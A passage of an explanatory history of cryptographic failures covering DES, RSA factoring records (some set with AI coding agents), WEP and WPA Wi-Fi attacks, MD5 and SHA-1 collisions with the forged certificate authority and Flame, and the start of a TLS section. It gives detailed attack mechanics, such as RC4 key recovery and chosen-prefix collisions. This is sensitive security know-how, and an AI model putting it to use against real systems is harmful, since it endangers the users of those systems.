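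Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi later found a better attack, which needed 2⁴³ known plaintexts, and in 1994 he used it to recover a DES key in 50 days with 12 workstations. But that much plaintext is about 70,000 gigabytes, which no ordinary user would encrypt under one key, whereas a key search needs only a block or two of known plaintext. Users could also repair DES without redesigning it by applying it three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES.

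Critics could calculate the number of possible keys from the published description, but judging the cipher's tables required a method that IBM and the NSA were keeping secret.

### Forty quadrillion years

An attacker recovers an RSA private key by factoring the public number *n* into its two primes rather than by trying every possible key, so a forecast of RSA's strength has to allow for better factoring methods as well as faster computers.

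In August 1977 the columnist Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the general public. Its inventors supplied a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Gardner reported an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 contributors factored RSA-129 between September 1993 and April 1994, according to *Integer factorization records*. The message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage."

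This looks like a failure to foresee progress, but most of the error was already there in 1977. When the inventors published their full paper a few months later, they gave the number of steps that the best known method would need:

exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*))

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or some 19,000 years at a million steps a second. The volunteers used about 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions a second, spread over many machines for eight months. A step isn't the same as an instruction, so the close match is partly luck, but the formula was roughly right and the famous figure was more than a trillion times too high.

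### Hardware, algorithms and organisation

The volunteers succeeded largely through better organisation. Sharing a computation among many machines does not reduce the total work, but it allows people who could never buy the computers themselves to complete it.

In 1996 a team set the next record by factoring RSA-130 with the number field sieve, a newer algorithm than the quadratic sieve used on RSA-129. RSA-130 is one digit longer but took only a fraction of the computation. This saving came from the better algorithm, since two years of hardware progress would make the computation faster without reducing the total amount required.

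RSA-155, a 512-bit number, shows the effect of hardware. In 1999 a large group spent months factoring it with the number field sieve. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes how Christoph Heinrichs and Fabian Januszewski factored it again in July 2026, running the quadratic sieve entirely on graphics processors (GPUs). The quadratic sieve is the slower algorithm, so the improvement must have come from the hardware and from software written to exploit it.

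The latest records combine faster hardware with better engineering:

| Number | Bits | Factored | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |

Factoring RSA-250 in 2020 took tens of thousands of machines a few months (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition later factored RSA-260 with the help of its AI coding agent, Devin. He used the same algorithm but adapted its heaviest stages to run on GPUs, and the computation cost about $414,000 at market prices. Lu estimated a roughly tenfold saving in sieving, the longest stage (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used the company's model Claude to adapt existing software for RSA-896,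 and the run took ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 was "certainly feasible", though not easy. The record had probably stood for six years partly because few people wanted to do the programming, and AI agents have greatly reduced that work.

The work of the number field sieve grows roughly as

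exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

This formula is too crude to predict a running time but useful for comparing two sizes. It makes RSA-896 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260, which predicts 35 GPU-years. Weis needed about 30, so his record shows no sign of a mathematical advance. The formula makes a 1024-bit number about 78 times as hard as RSA-260, which would cost $32 million at Lu's prices. That is close to the $30 million in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

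A 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, is about 90 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-260. Extra length adds less security to RSA than to an ordinary cipher. Doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion, while doubling a DES key would multiply it by 72 million billion. The estimate also depends on nobody finding a better algorithm. In December 2026, AI companies reported undisclosed weaknesses in some public-key mathematics, although the paper Anthropic had published on 30 November left RSA intact (Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*).

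### DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

An attacker may not need to factor an RSA key to forge a signature. In September 2026 researchers forged a 1024-bit RSA signature with 1,380 core-years of computation over five months. Schneier (2026) noted that the idea dated from 2007, that it did not reveal the private key, and that it worked only on signatures without the usual formatting, called padding. Multiplying the unpadded RSA signatures on two numbers gives a valid signature on their product. Roughly, the attacker gets a device to sign billions of chosen numbers, then combines the results into a signature on a number the device never signed.

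In November, Google DeepMind and its academic partners reported that two AI agents had repeated the computation in 3.2 days, using 391 core-years of work. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, attributes the gain mainly to better code and organisation. The calendar time fell by a factor of about 47, but the amount of computation fell only by a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of 13 came from using more processors at once, up to 300,000.

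The agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device, with a test problem known in advance. A real attacker would need a device that would answer about four billion requests. DeepMind also found that padding gives no extra protection if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the device signs. For the shorter hashes in common use, such as SHA-256, the researchers estimated that a new method would be about 1,600 times faster than the old one, but they have not yet run it at a realistic size. The attack fails if the device hashes the message itself.

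DeepMind's second paper proposes a way to factor many keys together. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already analysed how an attacker could share work between keys. In the new proposal, preparation would cost about as much as breaking one 1024-bit key, and each key would then cost about a thirtieth of that to break. If breaking one key alone costs $30 million, breaking thirty together would cost about $60 million instead of $900 million. These estimates rest on a mathematical model because nobody has implemented the algorithm yet.

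*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both methods. NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit keys, but it still lets systems verify old signatures, and a forger would look for systems that do.

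## Why did Wi-Fi's first encryption fail although it used a respected cipher?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published Wi-Fi's first encryption system, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), in 1997 as part of 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi. WEP used the RC4 cipher, which also protected web traffic. Its original 40-bit key was even shorter than that of DES, which lasted until computers could try every possible key. Manufacturers later lengthened WEP's key to 104 bits, but this made the system hardly any safer because attackers could break it without trying keys. Within four years of its publication, researchers had defeated all of WEP's protections.

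### How WEP encrypted a packet

Everyone on a WEP network usually shared one secret key. To send a packet, a computer took four steps:

1. It computed a 32-bit checksum, a short number that changes if the message changes, and attached it to the message.
2. It chose a 24-bit nonce and put it in front of the secret key.
3. It fed the nonce and key into RC4, which produced a keystream.
4. It combined the keystream with the message and checksum by XOR, and sent the result along with the nonce, which anyone could read.

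The receiver decrypted the packet and tested the checksum.

### Too few nonces

The nonce was there to prevent keystream reuse, but 24 bits give only 16.8 million values. In their 2001 paper *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner calculated that a busy access point (the base station of a Wi-Fi network) would use them all in less than half a day. Nonces chosen at random repeated even sooner, because the chance of a repeat among N values reaches one half after about 1.18 × √N choices, which here is about 4,800 packets, or 12 seconds of traffic at the same rate. The network cards that the team examined reset the nonce to zero whenever they were plugged in, so low values were reused often. The standard did not even require a sender to change the nonce.

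An eavesdropper who knew the contents of one packet could work out its keystream and read every other packet with the same nonce. He could create a packet with known contents by emailing someone on the network. If he saved the keystream for each nonce, he would eventually have a table of all 16.8 million, about 24 gigabytes in size, and could read every packet. The table's size depended on the length of the nonce, so a longer key did not help.

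### Altering a packet without the key

WEP's checksum, CRC-32, was designed to catch random transmission errors. Borisov and colleagues exploited the fact that it is linear: c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y), where c is the checksum. To flip certain bits of an encrypted message M, an attacker writes a pattern Δ with a 1 in each of those places, computes c(Δ), and XORs both into the packet. The receiver then decrypts

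(M ⊕ Δ, c(M) ⊕ c(Δ)) = (M ⊕ Δ, c(M ⊕ Δ))

and finds that the checksum fits. The attacker needs neither the key nor the rest of the message.

An attacker who could alter encrypted packets could make the access point decrypt traffic for him. He captured a packet, changed its destination to his own computer on the internet and sent it again. The access point decrypted the packet and forwarded it to him. Internet packets carry a second checksum that covers the address, and correcting it could take several tries, but the access point silently ignored failed attempts.

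The login procedure had a related flaw. The access point sent a random 128-byte challenge unencrypted, and the user's computer returned it encrypted. Anyone who overheard both could XOR them to get the keystream. Because WEP accepted old nonces, they could then use that keystream to answer every later challenge.

### How RC4 leaked the key

All of these attacks would have worked against any stream cipher. The same year, *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) described an attack that recovered the secret key itself.

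RC4 starts with a list, S, of the numbers 0 to 255 in order, so S[0] = 0, S[1] = 1 and so on, and uses the key to shuffle it. For each position i from 0 to 255, RC4 adds S[i] and the next byte of the key to a running total j, then swaps S[i] with S[j]. All sums wrap round at 256. To produce keystream, RC4 sets i and j back to 0. For each byte of keystream, it adds 1 to i, adds S[i] to j, swaps S[i] with S[j], and outputs the number at position S[i] + S[j].

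In WEP the first three bytes of this key were the nonce, so an attacker could follow the first three swaps. Suppose the nonce is 3, 255, 100 and the first secret byte is 50:

| i | Key byte | New value of j | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | S[0] = 3, S[3] = 0 |
| 1 | 255 | 3 + 1 + 255 = 259, which wraps to 3 | S[1] = 0, S[3] = 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 + 2 + 100 = 105 | S[2] = 105, S[105] = 2 |
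| 3 | 50 (secret) | 105 + 1 + 50 = 156 | S[3] = 156, S[156] = 1 |

If the remaining 252 swaps do not change S[0], S[1] and S[3], the first keystream byte is S[3], or 156. The attacker knows the 105 and the 1, so he subtracts them and gets 50.

The three entries survive only about 5% of the time, and otherwise the calculation gives a nearly random answer. But 60 packets whose nonces begin 3, 255 will give the right byte about three times, while most wrong values will not appear. The attacker then uses that byte to find the next one, from packets whose nonces begin 4, 255. The attacker can get the first keystream byte of any packet because every message begins with the same known byte.

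Fluhrer and colleagues estimated that collecting enough suitable nonces would take between one and four million packets. The work grew in proportion to the key's length, so a 104-bit key took 2.6 times as much work to recover as a 40-bit key, whereas brute force would have taken 2⁶⁴ times as much. Soon after a draft of the paper appeared, Adam Stubblefield, John Ioannidis and Aviel Rubin recovered a 104-bit key after listening to a network for an evening. Web encryption also used RC4, but it wasn't vulnerable to this attack because it first hashed the secret and the nonce together.

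Attackers soon needed much less traffic. The Register (2007) reported that the first attack had needed more than five million packets in practice, and that a hacker called KoreK reduced this to hundreds of thousands in 2004. In 2007 Erik Tews, Andrei Pyshkin and Ralf-Philipp Weinmann of Darmstadt University of Technology needed 85,000 packets for a 95% chance of success. About 40,000, which they could collect in under a minute, gave them an even chance. To generate traffic, they captured one encrypted request that always produces a reply and sent it repeatedly. WEP did not reject repeated packets, so the network answered each time with a fresh nonce. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* later described an attack that needed only 22,500 packets for an even chance and less than five seconds of computing on a PC.

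### What the committee knew

The committee's papers show that its members had noticed several of these dangers. Fischer (1995), in *Bumps On The Road To Privacy*, warned them about repeated nonces and calculated that the eavesdropper's table would take up 38.65 gigabytes. He thought the attack would require a patient listener and a user who left the key unchanged. But changing a WEP key meant reconfiguring every computer on the network, so people rarely did it.

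A month later the members voted on a draft. In *Section 5 comments from Ballot on Draft Standard D2* (Hayes, 1995), one member pointed out that the login exchange revealed keystream, and asked for a note telling manufacturers not to reuse that nonce. He saw that an eavesdropper could use the keystream to read other packets, but he did not mention that the eavesdropper could also log in. Another member wanted to delete this login method because it added no security. Deleting it would have removed the flaw. About half of the comments corrected spelling or wording.

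Several members also wanted to shorten the checksum to 16 bits because CRC-32 was slow in software. Fischer calculated that the shorter version would wrongly accept 0.0015% of bad packets. That figure is correct for random errors, but an attacker who adjusts the checksum himself succeeds every time, whatever its length.

The committee's worst mistake was about RC4. IEEE 802.11's original proposal, *WEP* (1994), stated that senders could transmit the nonce openly because it revealed nothing about the key, and recommended changing the nonce often to prevent statistical attacks on the key. Fluhrer and colleagues' statistical attack works because the nonce changes.

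Bagby (1995), in *Presentation Material for the RC4*, assured the committee that the cipher had "withstood cryptographic test of time". RC4 was then eight years old, but it had been a trade secret until someone leaked it in 1994. Fluhrer and colleagues acknowledge that in September 1995, the month of the ballot, David Wagner published the special case in the table above. This was the first published weakness, and it appeared about two years before the standard.

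Export rules partly explain the choice of RC4. In an earlier proposal from Apple, *The RT Data Confidentiality Algorithm* (1994), Lynn advertised that the algorithm had US export approval. Fischer advised against replacing RC4 because versions with keys of up to 40 bits could get approval quickly, and Bagby described RC4 as the only technical solution anyone had proposed. But export rules cannot explain the other faults, which remained in the products with 104-bit keys.

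Borisov and colleagues blamed a lack of expertise. They argued that designing a secure protocol takes knowledge that network engineers don't normally have, and that the committee should have invited cryptographers to review the design. The standard was public, but a copy cost hundreds of dollars. Cryptographers had known for years that a CRC can't stop deliberate tampering. The committee's papers support the view that it lacked expertise. Its engineers identified real problems but judged them by the standards of their own field, such as error rates and processing speed.

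In the committee's defence, it never promised strong security. The proposal described WEP as "at least as secure as a wire", which is a modest standard. But attackers could target WEP from the car park, whereas they would have to enter the building to tap an office cable. Arbaugh, Shankar and Wan (2001) added that the committee had left key management and robust authentication for others to solve.

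### WPA: a repair for old hardware

Millions of people already owned WEP equipment that could not run a better cipher, so Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), which the industry released in 2003, kept RC4. Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that WPA worked on existing network cards after a firmware update. WPA mixed the nonce thoroughly with the key before RC4 used them, lengthened the nonce to 48 bits, and added a check that depended on a secret key.

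Old cards had slow processors, so the designers had to make this check weak. To compensate, they had a network shut down for a minute if it detected two forgeries within a minute. In 2008 Tews and Martin Beck worked within that limit to decrypt a short packet in about 15 minutes, without learning the key. This was a much smaller break than any of those against WEP, and by then buyers had been able to choose a stronger alternative for four years.

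### WPA2: what the proof left out

The alternative was WPA2, which arrived in 2004 and required new hardware. It used AES with 128-bit keys and 48-bit nonces. Its nonces would last about 21,000 years at the rate that exhausted WEP's in half a day.

A device joins a WPA2 network through an exchange of four messages, called a handshake:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device sends back a random number of its own. Each side combines both numbers with the secret they share, which normally comes from the Wi-Fi password, to get a fresh session key.
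3. The access point confirms that it has the session key.
4. The device acknowledges this, installs the key and sets the counter that supplies its nonces to zero.

Radio messages often get lost, so the access point repeats the third message if it receives no reply. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven showed how to exploit this. An attacker relays messages between the two sides and holds back the fourth. The access point then repeats the third, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its counter to zero. Its next packets reuse old nonces with the same key, so they also reuse the same keystream.

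The device has also sent the fourth message twice, first in readable form and then, after installing the key, in encrypted form. By comparing the two, the attacker gets some of the keystream and can decrypt a later packet that uses it, without learning the session key or the password. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after installing it, so the second time they installed an all-zero key.

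Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, noted that the handshake had resisted every attack except password guessing for more than a decade, and that researchers had separately proved that the session key stays secret and that the encryption is secure. Speaking to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies equipment, Vanhoef stressed that the 2005 handshake proof had shown only that the key stays secret.

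The encryption proof assumes that a sender never uses a nonce twice with the same key. The handshake proof covered the messages that create the key but did not model its installation on a device, so it could not rule out a second installation, which resets the nonces and violates the encryption proof's assumption. Both theorems are still correct, but as with RC4 in WEP, the system used a sound component under conditions its guarantee did not cover.

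The basic repair was much easier than replacing WEP, because a device only has to avoid resetting its counter when it receives a key it has already installed. But a year later, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Release the Kraken* showed how to bypass the official countermeasure and identified mistakes in some manufacturers' patches.

### WPA3

WPA2 still let an attacker record one handshake and then test password guesses on his own computers. WPA3, announced in 2018, introduced a handshake meant to force him to contact the network for every guess. In 2019 Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen found two ways to restore the old attack. On some devices, the time taken to process the password depended on the password itself, so an attacker could measure the delays and later use them to rule out wrong guesses. The second way was a downgrade attack, which worked because many networks accepted both WPA2 and WPA3 with the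 same password. An attacker who imitated such a network could get a device to begin the WPA2 handshake, which gave him enough to start guessing. Vanhoef and Ronen thought a more open design process would have avoided these flaws. Borisov and colleagues had recommended a more open process 18 years earlier.

In 2021 Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a set of attacks that affected every version of Wi-Fi security from WEP to WPA3 and exploited some faults as old as Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi splits a long message into fragments and encrypts each separately, and one of the attacks works because receivers would join fragments encrypted under different keys. In 1995 Fischer had objected to encrypting fragments separately, partly because nothing would then check the message as a whole, though he considered this a small hole at most. He was roughly right about its size, since the attack works only in unusual circumstances.

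AirSnitch, which a team including Vanhoef published in 2026, targets client isolation, a setting that should stop users of the same Wi-Fi network from reaching each other's devices. Devices on a network normally share a key for broadcast messages, and one AirSnitch attack uses that key to send packets directly to another user. The attacker must be able to join the network but does not have to break WPA3's encryption.

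## How did MD5 and SHA-1 go from first doubts to forged certificates?

WEP's checksum caught accidental errors, but anyone could construct a second message with the same checksum. Digital signatures need a fingerprint that nobody can match with a second message, and from the 1990s most designers used the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 to produce it. Cryptographers found the first weakness in MD5 within about a year of its publication, but companies that every web browser trusted were still using it to sign certificates fifteen years later.

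Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, designed MD5 for digital signatures. In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) presented it as a more cautious version of his earlier MD4, which seemed to be spreading faster than the reviews of it justified. He conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2⁶⁴ operations and finding a message with a particular hash about 2¹²⁸.

### The birthday bound

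An MD5 hash has 128 bits, but collisions are much easier to find than that length suggests, because any two inputs can match. In a room of 23 people, the chance that somebody shares your birthday is about 6%, but the chance that at least two people share a birthday is just over half, because the group contains 253 pairs.

An attacker who will accept any collision has the same advantage. If he hashes 2⁶⁴ files, they form about 2¹²⁷ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching, so he will probably find a match after hashing around that many files. In general, an n-bit hash gives at most n/2 bits of security against collisions. SHA-1 has 160-bit hashes, so its birthday bound is 2⁸⁰.

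Computing 2⁶⁴ hashes takes 585 years at a billion hashes a second. In 2019, the Bitcoin network could compute that many in under a second, so MD5's output would be too short today even if the algorithm had no flaws.

### One block at a time

Both functions cut a message into blocks of 512 bits. They keep an internal state, which is 128 bits long in MD5 and 160 in SHA-1, and which starts at a value fixed in the specification. A compression function, f, then mixes in one block at a time:

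H₀ = fixed value, Hᵢ = f(Hᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the i-th block, and the last state is the hash. If two messages of equal length reach the same state, an attacker can add the same ending to both and their hashes will still match.

Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård had each shown that if nobody can find collisions in the compression function f, nobody can find them in a hash function built this way.

### The warnings of 1993 and 1996

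Den Boer and Bosselaers published the first result against MD5's compression function in *Collisions for the compression function of MD5* (1994), after presenting it at a conference in 1993. They found a message block for which the function produced the same output from two starting states that differed in only four bits. The search took about 2¹⁶ operations, which is trivial for a PC.

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company for which Rivest had developed MD5, replied with *On "Pseudocollisions" in the MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Kaliski and Robshaw, 1993). Kaliski and Robshaw pointed out that a real collision would almost always involve two different message blocks, and that the states going into them would generally be unrelated. The new attack used a single block and two nearly identical states, and they saw no way to extend it to real collisions. They thought it reasonable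 to believe that MD5 "remains secure".

They were right that this attack led no further, but it had removed one reason for trusting MD5. As Dobbertin (1996) observed in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, the theorem of Merkle and Damgård no longer applied to MD5.

Dobbertin, who worked for Germany's information security agency, came much closer to a real collision with his own attack. It used the same starting state for two different blocks. MD5 divides each block into 16 words and uses each word four times over 64 steps. Dobbertin's two blocks differed only in the fifteenth word, which enters at steps 15, 26, 36 and 51. He made the difference introduced at step 15 cancel at step 26, and the one introduced at step 36 cancel at step 51. Finding such a pair took about ten hours on a PC.

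Dobbertin's attack was incomplete because his method determined the starting state along with the blocks, and that state was not the one in MD5's specification. He expected further work to overcome this. He wrote that the attack did not yet threaten practical uses but "comes rather close", and he advised against using MD5 in new signature systems.

RSA Laboratories now agreed, and in November Robshaw (1996) warned its customers in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5* that full collisions might soon follow. He recommended SHA-1 in general, but thought existing products could probably wait to switch until the "normal product release cycle".

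### Wang's collisions

In August 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced full collisions for MD5 at a conference in Santa Barbara. Their first examples used the wrong byte order, but *MD5 collisions?*, a mailing-list discussion of the announcement, records that they contacted China and had two new collisions by the next morning.

Their method was a form of differential cryptanalysis, the technique that IBM's designers had protected DES against. The attacker chooses a small difference between two messages and plans how it should spread through the internal state and then cancel. This plan is called a differential path. A hash function has no secret key, so the attacker can watch every step and adjust the message to keep the difference on the path, whereas someone attacking a cipher has to hope that the path holds. Each of MD5's first 16 steps brings in a new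 word of the message, so the attacker can force the early part of the path and then try many variations until the later part holds by chance.

Wang's team used two blocks, the first to introduce a small planned difference between identical states and the second to cancel it. The first block took about an hour to find on an IBM supercomputer, and the second took a few minutes at most. The method worked from any starting state, which removed the obstacle that had stopped Dobbertin.

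Finding MD5 collisions soon became faster. By March 2005 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima claimed to need eight hours on a laptop, according to Financial Cryptography's *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005). A year later he needed about a minute.

### From any collision to a useful one

Wang's blocks looked like random data, and nobody could make them spell out a contract. But an attacker could put them after any beginning, P, and before any ending, S. If C and C′ are the colliding blocks and ‖ means "followed by", then

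MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P ‖ C′ ‖ S)

In 2005 the German researchers Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks used colliding blocks of data to make two documents with the same hash. One displayed a letter of recommendation and the other an order granting access to secret files. Each file contained both texts and an instruction to display one or the other depending on the colliding block. A signature on the letter was therefore also valid for the order, although anyone who opened the file in a text editor could have seen the trick.

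Certificates were a more valuable target. A web certificate is a file that states a website's name and public key. A company called a certification authority signs it, and browsers have a built-in list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Also in 2005, Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang hid colliding blocks inside the public keys of two certificates, where random-looking data attracts no attention. But everything before the colliding blocks had to be identical, and the name comes before the key in a certificate. Both certificates therefore named the same owner, so they were of little use for impersonation.

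Marc Stevens, then a master's student in Eindhoven, removed that restriction in 2007 with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two beginnings can be completely different:

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

After P and P′, the two internal states are unrelated. The attacker appends random bits to each until the difference between the states is one he can remove. This birthday search takes most of the computing. He then adds a few more blocks, each with its own differential path, to remove the difference piece by piece.

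### The forged authority

In July 2008 Stevens, Lenstra, de Weger and four others set out to try this on a real certification authority. They first collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted, according to *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008). About 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and 97% of those came from one company, RapidSSL.

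To compute a chosen-prefix collision, the team had to know everything that came before the colliding block, including the serial number and time of issue, which the certificate authority filled in. Both were predictable at RapidSSL because its automated system numbered certificates in order and issued each one exactly six seconds after the buyer's last click.

The team bought a certificate on a Thursday night to learn the current serial number. RapidSSL usually issued between 800 and 1,000 certificates by Sunday night, so they chose a number about 1,000 higher and computed a collision for it over the weekend. On Sunday they bought more certificates until the counter stood just below their target, then placed the real order at the planned second. They failed on the first three weekends because a certificate arrived a second late or another customer took a number. They succeeded on the fourth,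 having spent $657 on certificates.

They had to line up the two certificates byte by byte:

| Bytes | Certificate that RapidSSL signed | Forged certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–499 | A website's name and the start of its public key | A new authority's name, its whole public key, "CA = TRUE" and the start of a comment |
| 500–703 | Colliding data, inside the public key | Colliding data, inside the comment |
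| 704–926 | The rest of the key, then "CA = FALSE" | The same bytes, still inside the comment |

The entry "CA = TRUE" let the holder of the forged certificate sign certificates for others. Browsers ignored the comment, so the "CA = FALSE" inside it had no effect.

The birthday search took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, and the remaining blocks took up to ten hours on a PC. The whole collision took about 2⁵¹ operations, about 8,000 times fewer than the birthday bound. In the intermediate states the team published, the two states differed in 27 of their 128 bits after the birthday search, 24 after the next block, 12 after the second, and none after the third.

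With this certificate the team could have impersonated any website, even one whose own certificate used a better hash function, because a browser trusts every authority on its list equally. They dated it to expire in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it, and announced the result in Berlin on 30 December 2008. Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, promptly stopped using MD5 for that brand's certificates. Authorities that used MD5 but gave their certificates random serial numbers had been safe from this attack, though Sotirov and colleagues suspected that most had chosen random numbers for other reasons.

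### Flame

Sotirov and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had already forged a certificate this way in secret, but could not rule it out. In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread across local networks disguised as a Windows update, with a signature that appeared to come from Microsoft.

Microsoft ran a licensing service for business customers that automatically issued certificates signed with MD5. Flame's makers used a chosen-prefix collision to turn one of these into a certificate for signing software. The forged certificate was dated February 2010, fourteen months after the Berlin announcement. Microsoft had responded to that announcement with a security advisory about MD5 collisions, but the licensing service still used MD5.

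Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. They evidently had capable cryptographers of their own, and outsiders do not know when they first had a working method. *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

### SHA-1

Dobbertin and RSA Laboratories had recommended SHA-1 as a replacement for MD5. The NSA designed SHA-1, and NIST published it in 1995. It has 80 steps and expands the 16 words of each block into 80, so a small difference between two messages spreads into many steps and is harder to cancel.

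In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that would take about 2⁶⁹ operations. This was some 2,000 times faster than the birthday bound, but too expensive for them to carry out. The later results came from attacks that researchers actually ran:

| Year | Result | Operations | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Collision attack on paper | 2⁶⁹ | None |
| 2015 | Collision in the compression function | 2⁵⁷·⁵ | 64 GPUs for 10 days |
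| 2017 | Full collision | about 2⁶³ | 6,500 CPU-years and 100 GPU-years, about $110,000 |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision | about 2⁶³ | 900 GPUs for two months, about $75,000 |

In 2015, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin published *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*. Like Dobbertin's attack on MD5, theirs used a starting state that the attackers chose. They estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing. One was found sixteen months later, compared with eight years for MD5 after the same stage.

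In February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, as described in *The first collision for full SHA-1*. The seminar notes *Understanding and Securing TLS* put the cost at $110,000, within the range forecast in 2015. According to the team's website, Shattered, the attack took the equivalent of 110 GPUs running for a year, while brute force would have needed 12 million, and an MD5 collision took one smartphone 30 seconds.

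The 2020 attack was more powerful and cheaper. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* describes how Leurent and Peyrin created two keys for the email encryption system PGP that carried different identities but had matching hashes. Anyone who signed the key in the attacker's name would unknowingly have vouched for the key in the victim's name too. Cryptomathic's *SHA-1 is practical and cost effective to crack now* reports that the attack cost $75,000. The main browsers had already stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, so the attack did not lead to a repeat of the RapidSSL forgery.

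### Was it reasonable to call the early results academic?

At each stage before 2008, defenders of MD5 could name something that the latest attack lacked:

| Year | What researchers could do | What a forger still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Make two starting states collide | Two different messages |
| 1996 | Make two blocks collide | MD5's own starting state |
| 2004 | Make two full messages collide | Control over their contents |
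| 2005 | Make certificates with different keys collide | Different names |
| 2007 | Make certificates with different names collide | The authority's serial number and time of issue |
| 2008 | Forge a certification authority | Nothing |

Every entry in the right-hand column was true at the time, but none was a reason to expect the next step to be hard. In 1996, the people who knew MD5 best expected somebody to take that step. SHA-1's users reasoned much as MD5's users had. Stevens and colleagues write that many companies were reluctant to replace SHA-1 because an actual collision had seemed impractical.

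Some published weaknesses never lead to forgeries. The published attack on full AES-128, for example, has threatened nobody, and a company could not keep up if it replaced its ciphers after every such paper. Dobbertin's attack on MD5 was different because he had run it against all 64 steps on a PC in less than a day. He had also recently broken MD4, a close relative, and Robshaw was struck by how quickly the same techniques carried over to MD5.

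Keeping MD5 was therefore defensible in 1993. It was hard to defend in new signature systems after 1996, and in any system that signed files supplied by strangers, as certification authorities do, after 2004. Cost does not seem to explain RapidSSL's delay. Verisign was already planning to remove MD5 from its website certificates by the end of January 2009, and it switched RapidSSL almost immediately when it had to respond to a forgery.

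### Uses that do not depend on collisions

A better defence of MD5 is that many of its users never needed protection against collisions. An attacker who finds a collision has to create both files himself. To forge a signature on a document somebody else has already written, he needs a second file that matches a hash he did not choose, and the birthday shortcut does not help him find one. Robshaw made this point in 1996, and it still holds. The best published attack of this general kind, which finds an input for a given hash, takes 2¹²³·⁴ operations, according to *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011). That is about 24 times faster than brute force, but would still take the Bitcoin network some 14 billion years at its 2019 speed. Websites that had legitimately obtained MD5 certificates before 2008 therefore did not need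 to replace them.

HMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a shared secret key, also survived. It mixes the key into the hash before the message, so an attacker doesn't know the internal state needed to build a collision. Turner and Chen, writing for the body that sets internet standards, saw no urgent need to remove MD5 from existing HMAC systems, but advised against using it in new ones.

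This defence works only if users know which property of the hash function they rely on, and some got it wrong. One method of logging in to email was vulnerable to MD5 collisions, although it had looked safe because it hashed a secret password.

Turner and Chen still accept MD5 as a check against accidental errors. The organisers of the Berlin conference used it to let people check their downloads of the videos, including the talk about the forged authority.

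## Why has the protocol behind secure websites been broken so often?

A browser shows a padlock when it has used a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) to check a website's certificate and agree on encryption keys. The browser company Netscape created the protocol under the name SSL. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) dates SSL 2 to 1995, SSL 3 to 1996 and TLS 1.0 to 1999. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 followed in 2006 and 2008, and researchers found serious attacks on all five versions. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has done better so far.

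### The handshake

Before TLS 1.3, a browser and a server often set up a connection like this:

1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the ciphers it supports.
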